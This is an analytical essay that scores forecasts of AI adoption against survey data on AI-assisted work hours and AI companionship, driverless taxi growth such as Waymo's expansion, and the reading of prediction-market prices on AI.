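
AI companies' revenue grew faster than AI Digest's respondents expected, but revenue doesn't measure how many people use AI or how much of their work it helps with. We need surveys of use to score adoption forecasts, and different surveys' figures for the same country can differ tenfold depending on what they count.

### What counts as adoption

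"Adoption" can mean that someone has tried AI, that they use it every week, that their employer uses it somewhere in the business, or that it helps with a certain share of working hours. The table shows how much these measures differed in the United States in spring 2026.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
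| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
| Firms that use AI in any part of the business | 17–20% |
| Work hours with help from generative AI | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% |

The figure for firms comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The other figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of working-age adults by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the share of adults, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the figures for the past week and for hours.

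Someone who asks a chatbot one work question a week counts fully in the first three rows but hardly at all in the last two. In a 40-hour work week, 6.3% is about two and a half hours and 2.2% is 53 minutes. These figures are averages over all workers, including the majority who don't use AI for their job.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025, which put AI adoption at about 18% of firms, 41% of workers and 78% in a poll of senior executives. According to TechInformed, the 78% is the share of the labour force employed at firms that have adopted AI, so large firms count for more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) applies employment weighting to the Census Bureau survey behind the 18% figure and gets 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two business surveys. The rest must come from differences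 in the wording, in how much use counts as adoption, and in who answers. Executives may know about projects that other respondents don't, or may want their firms to sound modern.

The Census Bureau has also changed its question. It used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and Goldschlag reports that the share that did rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), and the share was about 18%. Treating the two series as one would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in three months.

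### The record since ChatGPT

Gallup found that the share of employees who use AI in their job at least a few times a year rose from 21% in the second quarter of 2023 to 50% in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 53% for August 2026, when 32% used AI at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily. Gallup asks about AI of every kind, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for generative AI.

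*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that the share of workers using generative AI for their job fell from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31% in the fourth. The share then rose every quarter, reaching 45% in the second quarter of 2026.

Surveys of the whole population show a similar rise. Pew found that 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT by 2025, about double the share in 2023, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*. By 2026, 49% used some AI chatbot, according to Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* gives a higher figure, 60%, even though it counts only use in the past month, which shows how much the results depend on the sample and the wording.

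OpenAI says ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, which Digital Applied (2026) labels a company claim without an independent audit. The figure is global and doesn't separate work from leisure, so it can't show whether a forecast about American workers was right.

Fortune (2026) reported signs in January that adoption among technology workers was levelling off, with about three in ten using AI daily. By August, 44% were using it daily, according to Gallup.

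How fast this is by historical standards also depends on the measure. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) count from each technology's first mass-market product and find that generative AI spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, but only about as fast as the personal computer at work. The overall comparison slightly overstates AI's lead, because a personal computer was an expensive purchase, while most people who tried ChatGPT already owned everything they needed to use it.

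AI use at work also lagged at first, rising only from 33.3% to 37.4% of workers between August 2024 and August 2025, while use outside work rose from 36.0% to 48.7% of adults, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. Use at work then rose by nearly eight percentage points over the next nine months.

### Growth in work hours

No survey or contest from before ChatGPT asked about chatbot use, so we can compare this record only with later forecasts. Even a 2023 forecast of workplace use would be hard to score, because Bick and colleagues didn't start measuring workplace use until August 2024.

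In its third wave, in autumn 2025, LEAP asked panellists to forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 4% at the end of 2025, 8% at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030, and they describe the superforecasters' forecasts as similar. The public's median for 2030 was 10%.

If a forecast F lies T years after a starting value B, the yearly growth it implies is

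g = (F/B)^(1/T) − 1.

The answer depends heavily on B. Panellists saw a starting value of 2% for September 2024. Bick and colleagues have since revised their estimate, and the figure for November 2024 is now 4.1%. The latest reading, for May 2026, is 6.3%.

| Forecast for the end of 2030 | Yearly growth from 2% (September 2024) | From 4.1% (November 2024) | From 6.3% (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
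| Experts, 18% | 42% | 27% | 26% |
| Public, 10% | 29% | 16% | 11% |

Between November 2024 and May 2026 the share grew by about 33% a year. If that rate continued, the share would reach 23.5% by the end of 2030, and both groups' forecasts would be too low, the public's by far more. But percentage growth usually slows as a technology spreads. A straight line through the same two readings adds about 1.5 percentage points a year and reaches only 13%, which is closer to the public's forecast. Which group looks more accurate today therefore depends on which of these two reasonable trend lines is used. The experts' median will be closer if the share ends above 14%.

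It helps to split the share of hours into two parts:

share of work hours = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours in which it assists.

In late 2024, 31.0% of workers used generative AI for their job, so the 4.1% of all work hours it assisted was about 13.2% of those workers' hours. By spring 2026, 45.2% of workers used it, for about 13.9% of their hours. These shares of users' hours are approximate because people who work long hours count for more in the total. Nearly all of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from additional users. The share of workers using AI dipped in late 2024, which may exaggerate their contribution, but even with the previous quarter's 33.3% as the starting point, additional users account for about 70% of the growth.

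If every worker in the country used AI as much as today's users do, it would assist in about 14% of work hours. The experts' forecast of 18% therefore requires users to use AI more intensively, even if every worker adopts it. The public's forecast of 10% would be met if 72% of workers used AI as much as current users do. At the recent pace of nearly ten percentage points a year, adoption would reach 72% in early 2029, though late adopters will probably use AI less.

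Some evidence suggests that use deepens with experience. Bick, Blandin, Deming and a co-author found that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, according to Equitable Growth. The average may have hardly moved because newcomers, who use AI less, keep joining. Use is still limited within most jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of individual tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

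The way the share is measured could keep it low. One LEAP panellist asked how to count a legal brief that used to take five hours and now takes AI thirty minutes. If only the thirty minutes count, a better AI lowers the share of assisted hours. If AI does the whole job alone, the survey counts no hours for it. So the experts could be right about how important AI is at work and still forecast this share too high.

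### How the baseline distorted the forecasts

The LEAP question was inconsistent about current use. Its background text said that generative AI assisted in 1.3% to 5.4% of work hours, a range with a midpoint of 3.35%. The question then gave the current value as 2.0% and described it as the range's average. Murphy and colleagues explain that the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the paper. A later version widened the range to 1.6% to 6.6%, which has a midpoint of 4.1%.

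If the share grew steadily between the two available readings, it was about 5.5% in late 2025. The experts' median forecast of 4% was therefore too low, although the result fell within the typical expert's range of 2.5% to 6%. They still overestimated growth, because they expected the share to double in fifteen months from the 2% they saw, and it grew by about a third in a year. A forecast of no change from the revised starting value would have been just as accurate as theirs.

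Nobody knows what the panel would have forecast with the right starting value, because that depends on how its members reasoned. The table shows two simple possibilities for their 2030 forecast.

| Forecast for the end of 2030 | As given | If panellists think in multiples | If they think in added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18% | 37% | 20% |
| Public | 10% | 20.5% | 12% |

Forecasters who think in multiples would have applied the experts' ninefold or the public's fivefold increase to 4.1%. If recent growth continued and use reached 23.5%, the public's adjusted forecast would be much closer than the experts'. Forecasters who think in added points would have raised their forecasts by only 2.1 points, and the experts' forecast would be closer. Forecasters with a firm idea of where AI will be in 2030 would have ignored the starting value and left their forecasts unchanged.

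Murphy and colleagues describe the experts' forecast of 18% as roughly four times the current level. That is correct for the revised figure, but the experts saw an earlier figure and thought they were predicting a ninefold increase. The ninefold increase is therefore the better measure of how much change they expected.

New statistics are often revised in this way. According to Digital Scholarship's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the first published estimates for August 2024 were that 28% of workers used generative AI at work and 24.1% had used it in the past week. The current figures for the same quarter are 33.3% and 28.2%.

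Even the revised level is very uncertain. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that each figure for assisted hours is the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds around 6.3% are proportionally as far apart as those around 4.1%, the true share in spring 2026 was between about 2.5% and 10%. At the upper bound, the share had already reached the public's forecast for 2030. LEAP's rules use the midpoint, so the question can have a definite answer even though the true share is poorly known.

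### Daily companionship

LEAP also asked what share of US adults would report using AI for companionship at least once a day. The starting value was 6%, from a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre, in which 16% said they had used AI for companionship at some point. The median expert expected 10% by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters again answered much like the experts, while the public expected 20% in 2040.

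The experts' forecasts imply that the use of AI for companionship will grow about 23% a year until the end of 2027, 18% a year over the full period to 2030, and 7% a year in the decade after that. They expected it to grow more slowly than AI assistance at work, and to slow down as it spread. Those with low forecasts doubted that a machine could replace human company, or thought demand would level off at about a quarter of adults, the share they believed go to therapy. Those with high forecasts pointed to loneliness and to the 25% of adults under 30 who had already tried AI companionship.

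No newer poll repeats the AP-NORC question, so nobody can calculate how much use has grown, and figures from other surveys aren't directly comparable. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. The difference from AP-NORC's 16% may not reflect growth, because "social interactions" is a broader term than "companionship". Neither figure measures daily use. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* found that 15% of respondents used AI daily for emotional support. This equals the experts' forecast for 2030, but the respondents came from many countries.

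The difference in wording could affect how the LEAP question resolves. AP-NORC asked about companionship and let people decide what that meant. LEAP's rules accept any credible national poll that asks about companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. A poll that lists all four will probably find more than 6% even if behaviour hasn't changed. If such a poll had found 9% in July 2025, the experts' forecast for 2030 would require growth of only about 10% a year instead of 18%. The 6% starting value may therefore be too low for this question, as the starting value was for work hours, although nobody has revised the poll.

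### Do experts misjudge institutions?

Experts may understand what AI can do but overestimate how quickly employers will change, while the public may understand workplaces but underestimate AI. If so, experts' forecasts should be accurate for benchmarks but too high for adoption, and the public's should be too low for benchmarks but about right for adoption.

The part about the public's view of AI's abilities fits the evidence so far, since the public underestimated AI's performance on FrontierMath by more than experts did and expected AI to take years longer to manage long software tasks.

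The experts fit the explanation less well. They too underestimated AI scores on FrontierMath, and also on the coding benchmark. In their one adoption forecast that has come due, they also underestimated the level of adoption, but they overestimated its growth because the starting value was wrong. We don't yet know whether they expect too much adoption by 2030.

LEAP's question about barriers to adoption tests this explanation more directly. Panellists predicted what share of LEAP's experts would say in 2030 that each of nine obstacles had significantly slowed adoption compared with popular expectations in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that for the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations, the experts' median was 40% and the public's was 20%. For unreliable AI, the medians were 40% and 25%. The two groups gave similar answers on the other seven obstacles, between about 20%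 and 35%. Experts therefore expected more trouble from organisations than the public did, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. However, these are forecasts of how experts will vote, and someone can identify an obstacle correctly and still underestimate how much it slows adoption.

Business managers seem to expect change slightly too soon. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, and firms' stated plans implied that 22% would within six months. Through early May, the share stayed between 17% and 20%. The six months weren't quite over for the firms that answered last, but the increase was probably about half of what firms had planned. This evidence is about managers, and AI experts may not share their optimism.

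Predictions of AI use based on how well it suits the work in each job have been both too high and too low. One such prediction was that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do. Equitable Growth points to privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes in this kind of work. Yet 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about double the predicted share. Some LEAP panellists had argued that manual jobs would keep adoption low, and others that AI would reach those jobs through scheduling and planning. The laundry figure supports the second view, but no survey respondents reported using AI to drive trucks or present menus.

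Workers may also adopt AI without waiting for their employers. Gallup's August 2026 survey found that 26% of employees thought their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI, while 53% used it at least occasionally. Slow institutions therefore limit the number of users less than the number of hours they use AI, because employees can open a chatbot on their own but can rarely redesign their department's work around it. The experts' forecast of 18% depends on more intensive use than the public's 10%, so slow institutions are more likely to make it too high.

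A single forecast of AI-assisted work hours depends on beliefs about both AI's abilities and how workplaces will use it, so it can't show which belief is wrong. LEAP could separate the two by asking what share of work hours will be AI-assisted in 2030 under several fixed levels of AI ability. If experts and the public gave the same answers at each level, they would disagree only about AI's abilities. If experts gave higher answers at every level, the measured share in 2030 would show whether they had expected too much of employers.

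## Scoring driverless car forecasts

Most predictions about AI at work are too recent to score. Predictions about driverless cars go back further. Companies and engineers were already giving dates for them in 2012, and many of those dates have passed. LEAP's three groups also gave clearly different answers to a question about driverless taxis that has not yet been resolved.

### One phrase, several milestones

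The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over, though it may work only in certain areas or weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and no company claims to have reached it. Some early forecasts use an older American scale that stopped at Level 4, so the same level number can mean different things.

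"Driverless cars by 2020" is just as ambiguous. A driverless car on sale to the public has to work wherever its buyers live. A driverless taxi service in one city only has to work on streets that the operator has chosen, and the operator can send staff when a car gets stuck. For most cars to be driverless, people also have to replace the cars they already own. The United States has about 260 million cars, going by a calculation that the roboticist Brooks (2026) makes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year. Even if every new vehicle were driverless from tomorrow and replaced an ordinary one, reaching half the fleet would take

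(260 / 2) / 16 ≈ 8 years.

Someone can therefore be right about the first taxi service and decades out about the typical car.

Brooks argues that even today's driverless taxis fall short of Level 4, because they rely on remote staff in confusing situations. He says people believe this happens every few miles. California's figures suggest it is much rarer. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff assisted stationary Waymo cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. That count may leave out advice given to moving cars. LEAP treats Waymo's cars as Level 4, so the dispute is unlikely to affect how its question resolves.

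### Forecasts made between 2012 and 2019

The industry forecasts below are public statements by the companies or their leaders: Sergey Brin for Google, John Zimmer for Lyft and Elon Musk for Tesla.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2012 | Fully autonomous cars available by 2020 | Missed |
| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Missed by about three years; Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
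| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without a steering wheel carrying ride-hailing passengers in 2021 | Missed |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Missed |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020 | Missed |
| Members of IEEE, 2012 | Up to 75% of cars on the road autonomous by 2040 | Open |
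| IEEE survey, 2014 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2035 | Open |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Even chance that machines can drive trucks by 2027 | Open |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city, not before 2021 | Right, unless Waymo's 2020 service near Phoenix counts |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, not before 2025 | Right |
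| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city, not before 2032 | About eight years too late |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, not before 2028 | Open, probably right |
| Online public sample, 2014–2019 | Most cars in the respondent's country can drive fully automatically by 2030 (median) | Out of reach in the United States |
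| US adults, May 2017 | Most vehicles driverless in under 10 years (9% of respondents) | Almost certainly wrong |
| US adults, 2018 | Autonomous cars common within 15 years (70% of respondents) | Open |

The companies missed every deadline in the table. Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true even by January 2026. He judges strictly, and someone who counts cars with remote assistance as driverless might say that a few came true late. Executives make such statements partly to attract investors and customers, so their misses are weak evidence about what their engineers expected. The 18 failures also aren't independent, because the same technical problems delayed every company.

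The engineers' forecasts are harder to fault because they aren't due yet. *Look Ma, No Hands! Driverless Vehicles* (The Auto Channel, 2012) reports an announcement by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that its members expected autonomous vehicles to make up as much as 75% of cars by 2040. Because that figure is an upper limit, a share of 5% would hardly prove the forecast wrong. The 2014 survey gives a more definite date, but it isn't purely a survey of experts, since Autocar Pro (2014) lists university students and government agencies among the more than 200 respondents. The AI researchers' forecast for trucks comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which asked about feasibility, not use.

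Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he made his predictions in reaction to hype, such as fears that truck driving jobs were about to disappear. His record is far better than the executives', but he chose an easier format. A prediction of "not before 2028" is wrong only if the milestone is reached earlier, and predicting "not before 2100" for every milestone would have produced few mistakes so far. His dates are informative mainly because several were close enough to fail, and one did. By his own account, San Francisco got a service that looks like his 2032 milestone eight years early, although he doesn't fully accept it because of the remote staff.

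### What the public expected

Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 US adults in May 2017. Asked when most vehicles on the road would be driverless, 9% said in under 10 years and 56% said in 10 to 49 years, as Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes toward driverless vehicles* reports. The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey* gives the remaining answers: 23% said 50 to 100 years, 5% said more than a century and 8% said never. If the 56% spread their guesses evenly over their 40 years, the median is

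10 + 40 × (50 − 9) / 56 ≈ 39 years,

or about 2056. That is a much later date than the IEEE's members had in mind, and Lyft's claim the year before would have seemed wild to most of these respondents.

*When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2019) reported a much earlier median date, 2030, from 15 online surveys of 18,970 people in 128 countries. The researchers recruited respondents online and asked about cars that can drive themselves, which people might still drive by hand. Those differences could explain some of the 26-year gap between the medians, but probably not most of it. The calculation about replacing cars rules out 2030 for the United States, since only four years remain. The researchers also found that the later they asked, the fewer people expected most cars to drive themselves by 2020. Respondents may have noticed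 that progress was slow, or that 2020 was getting close.

Halsey (2018), in *Most People Expect Driverless Cars To Become Common*, describes the survey from HNTB, an engineering firm, in which 70% of Americans expected autonomous cars to be common within 15 years. The cars are already common in San Francisco, but "common" has no threshold, so supporters and sceptics could both claim to be right in 2033.

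Companies eventually opened driverless taxi services, but none of these polls asked ordinary adults when the first would open, so they don't show whether the public foresaw it. The typical American in Pew's survey expected the driverless share of all cars to grow more slowly than companies predicted, and events so far have supported that view.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo had opened in 14 US cities by September 2026, up from five at the end of 2025 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Brooks calculated in January that Waymo would need to double to ten cities in 2026 and then quintuple in 2027 to reach 50 before the date in his forecast. It still needs 3.6 times as many cities by the end of 2027.

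Waymo is also expanding in the cities it already serves. On 14 October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

Other American operators are much smaller. When Brooks wrote in January 2026, Tesla's service in Austin had started with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. Musk had promised 500 cars there by the end of 2025, then reduced the target to doubling the fleet. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Avride had completed more than 100,000 rides through Uber in Dallas by November 2026 (Koetsier, 2026, *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of*), while Waymo carries that many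 passengers in California in two days.

China has more driverless taxis than the United States but earns much less from them. DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (2026) counts over 6,700 in six Chinese cities and nearly 6,000 in 14 American ones. It values the Chinese market at about $150 million and the American market at about $700 million, and estimates that their combined value doubled in 2026. LEAP's question covers only US trips.

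### Estimating the national share

No company or agency publishes the driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, so LEAP's organisers estimated the starting value. They divided Waymo's 36,000 rides a day by about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, which gives 0.27%. They dated this estimate to the end of 2024, but the 36,000 figure comes from a report by Waymo in April 2025.

The same method can give a rough figure for September 2026. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, passes on a count by Bloomberg of at least 3,800 Waymo cars nationwide, about 2,100 of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. Each Californian car therefore makes about 24 trips a day. If cars elsewhere are as busy, the national share is

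3,800 × 24 / 13,600,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Cars in newer cities are probably less busy. If they were half as busy as the Californian cars, the share would be about 0.5%. If all of the nearly 6,000 driverless taxis that DIGITIMES counts were as busy as Waymo's Californian cars, the share would be about 1.1%. Herger's own guess of 4 million Waymo rides a month is too high, because it includes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, about as many as the state's data show for all of California.

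In a few cities, the share is already far higher. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (reported in Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Their share of trips is lower if their rides cost more, and one LEAP panellist put Waymo's prices 30% to 40% above those of Uber and Lyft. If prices are 35% higher, 15% of spending is about 12% of trips.

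These city shares suggest that the national figure of 13.6 million trips a day may be too high. If 51,000 rides are 12% of trips in the two Californian areas, people there take about 425,000 trips a day, or only 3% of the national total. Yet the two areas hold about 5% of the population, and ride-hailing is probably more popular there than in small towns. The figures could be consistent if YipitData looked only at the districts Waymo serves. But if the true national total is a third lower, every driverless share of national trips rises by half, including the 0.27% that panellists saw. As with AI-assisted work hours, revising the starting value could change the scores.

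### LEAP's forecasts for 2027 and 2030

In summer 2025, the panel predicted what share of US ride-hailing trips vehicles at Level 4 or above would provide. That share was 0.27% at the end of 2024 and about 0.7% in September 2026. For each forecast, the table compares the growth required from the first figure with the growth still required from the second. The calculation is the same as for AI-assisted work hours, but the table gives growth as a yearly factor, so 2 means the share doubles every year.

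| Median forecast | For 2027 | For 2030 | Yearly growth factor, 2024 to 2027 | Yearly growth factor, 2024 to 2030 | Factor still needed for 2027 | Factor still needed for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.3% | 20% | 3.0 | 2.05 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 2.6 | 1.88 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 1.9 | 1.76 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Dan Mayland (superforecaster) | 2.2% | 17.3% | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

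The estimated share and Waymo's fleet have both been close to doubling each year. The share rose from 0.27% in April 2025 to 0.7% seventeen months later, a yearly factor of about 1.9. The fleet grew from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 3,800 in September 2026, a yearly factor of 2.0. But growth has slowed a good deal. One panellist noted that Waymo had grown about 8.5-fold in the year to March 2025, while its rides in California rose by only 50% in the year to September 2026.

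Part of the slowdown may be temporary. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July, and weekly rides in California then rose by about a quarter between the summer and September. But the fleet may also be growing faster than demand, in which case estimates based on the number of cars will overstate future rides. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 48% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter, up from 41% in the previous quarter.

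If the national share keeps doubling every year, it will reach about 1.6% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If it grows by 50% a year, as in California, it will reach 1.1% and 4%. The superforecasters' 2% is the closest median for 2027 in both cases. If the 2027 share is 1.6%, the quantile scoring rule gives a total penalty of 1.0 for the superforecasters' typical low, middle and high values, 3.8 for the public's and 6.7 for the experts'. The public would be closest only if several uncertain numbers all turned out in its favour, for example if the share is already 1.1%, the true number of trips is a third lower than LEAP assumed, and the share keeps doubling every year.

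The forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet. If the share keeps doubling every year, it will almost exactly match the public's forecast of 12%. If it grows by 50% a year, all three groups' forecasts will be too high, and the superforecasters' will be the closest. For the experts' forecast of 20% to be right, growth would have to speed up slightly and stay at that rate for four years, though growth usually slows.

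### Why the experts went higher

A panellist whom Murphy and colleagues quote started from Waymo's 1,500 cars and its plan for 3,500 by 2026. Extending that growth, the panellist projected 8,200 cars making 1.4% of trips at the end of 2027, and 104,000 cars making 18% at the end of 2030. The projection has been very good so far. The fleet passed 3,500 on time, and the panellist's assumption of 24 rides per car per day matches the figure for California.

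But the panellist then raised the forecast, expecting that Tesla could deploy five times as many cars because it already had the factories. Other panellists with high forecasts also counted on Tesla. That may explain why the median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, five times what Waymo's trend suggested. Reaching 7.3% would take about 41,000 driverless taxis at 24 rides a day each, seven times as many as DIGITIMES counted in October 2026.

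Mayland described his reasoning in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute. He first checked how the question defined its terms and how the organisers had calculated the 0.27%. He then looked at how other technologies had spread. They typically spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and he judged that driverless taxis were near the start of the fast phase. Figures from analysts and from Waymo suggested a doubling every year. Three doublings of 0.27% give 2.2%, and six give 17.3%.

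Before settling on a number, he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. It might be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned cars already on the road into driverless taxis, or too high if an accident led to a backlash. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and physical obstacles, and had assumed that fast progress in AI would quickly put more driverless cars on the road.

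His 2027 forecast was close to those of the other superforecasters, but his 2030 forecast of 17.3% was more than twice their median of 8%. The others presumably expected growth to slow sooner.

### Have broken promises made forecasters too cautious?

Some panellists lowered their forecasts because driverless cars had a notorious history of overpromising, and one wrote that success had always seemed much closer than it was. The superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, and theirs look closest for 2027, which suggests that this caution did not go too far. On this evidence, the experts and the public overestimated near-term growth, despite more than ten years of missed deadlines.

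Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had done worse on earlier, unrelated questions tended to predict faster growth in driverless rides. The link is weak, but it suggests that low forecasts of this growth reflected careful thinking more than cynicism.

Overcorrection is easier to see in forecasts about what the technology can do. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis able to go anywhere in part of a city would arrive eight years later than they did, though his predictions about how many cities would have them have held up. Distrust of old promises may also partly explain why only a third of the public told Pew in 2024 that AI would mean fewer jobs for truck drivers, though Pew didn't ask for reasons. It is too early to tell whether forecasts for 2030 are too cautious. If the share keeps doubling, it will reach about 13%, above the 8% that superforecasters predicted.

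### Cars and software

A taxi service needs cars, depots, cleaners and permission to operate in each new city, whereas a chatbot can be available there on the day it launches. Waymo opened to the public two years before ChatGPT. By early 2026, about half of US adults used chatbots, while Pew found that 5% had ever ridden in a driverless car.

Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly into the physical world. The comparison fits the early years of driverless cars well. Since deployment began in earnest, however, driverless rides have grown faster in percentage terms than AI-assisted work hours, which rose by about a third a year. Driverless rides still look insignificant nationally because they started so low. A share that starts at 0.27% and doubles every year takes more than six years to reach 20%.

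Each doubling is also harder to supply than the last. At 24 rides per car, the experts' forecast for 2030 implies about 113,000 driverless taxis, and the superforecasters' forecast implies about 45,000. Some panellists doubted that Waymo could expand at all in places with ice and snow. Its Denver service, which opened in September 2026, will test that this winter.

Politics can slow deployment even where the cars work. According to *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026), Uber has lobbied in Washington, DC, and New Jersey for rules that would make driverless cars share a platform with human drivers. In Pew's 2017 survey, 87% of Americans favoured requiring a person in the driver's seat, a rule that would have removed most of the savings from driverless taxis.

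A single accident can also stop a company. In 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless unit, dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another car. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed the unit in 2024. If something similar stopped the whole industry's growth for one of Mayland's six years, his figure for 2030 would fall from 17.3% to 8.6%, almost exactly what the median superforecaster predicted.

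## Reading bets and prediction markets on AI

The members of the public, experts and superforecasters who answered LEAP's questions were invited to take part. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a contract can be read as the event's probability. Anyone with money can trade at any hour, so the forecast is always up to date, but nobody selects the traders and they can leave at any time.

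### From a price to a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system passes a certain exam within a year, and nothing otherwise. The "yes" side costs 60 cents and the "no" side 40 cents. Ignoring fees and the wait for payment, a buyer would expect to gain on average from "yes" if they thought a pass more than 60% likely, and from "no" if they thought it less likely.

Fees and waiting make the price less exact. Suppose each purchase carries a fee of 1 cent and a savings account pays 4% a year. A buyer of "yes" gives up 61 cents, which would have grown to 63.4 cents in the bank, so she should buy only if she puts the chance above 63.4%. A buyer of "no" gives up 41 cents, which would have grown to 42.6 cents, so she should buy only if she puts the chance of a pass below 57.4%. People with estimates in between have no reason to trade. For a price c, a fee f, an interest rate r and a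 wait of T years, this range runs from

1 − (1 − c + f)(1 + r)^T to (c + f)(1 + r)^T.

Long waits distort low prices most. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen can't profit from that knowledge unless "yes" costs more than

1 + f − (1 + r)^(−T),

which is 4.8 cents for a one-year contract and 15.5 cents for a four-year one. A price of 12 cents on human-level AI by the end of 2030 could therefore persist even if every trader thought it impossible. Some exchanges pay interest on money tied up in contracts, which removes most of this effect. Traders may also simply overpay for long shots. Undark (2026) reports that the political scientist Christopher Wlezien found cases of this in markets on US elections.

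### Does the money matter?

People trade contracts for real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets* describes Kalshi as the first fully regulated American exchange for such contracts, open since 2021, and Polymarket as a platform launched in 2020 on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. On Manifold, anyone can pose a question and people trade with play money. The site tried cash prizes but dropped them in early 2026, according to Ross Dawson's *Prediction markets*. Metaculus users state probabilities instead of trading contracts, and the site combines these into one forecast that gives recent answers more weight. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the site is not a prediction market, though its most accurate users can win cash prizes.

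*Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) bases its case on a 2003 experiment in which play-money and real-money traders predicted American football games about equally well. Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, the platform Steinhardt used for his contest. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) compared a market with teams that stated probabilities directly. The two methods tied, but small groups of proven forecasters beat large crowds under both, so the choice of forecasters seems to matter more than the choice of method.

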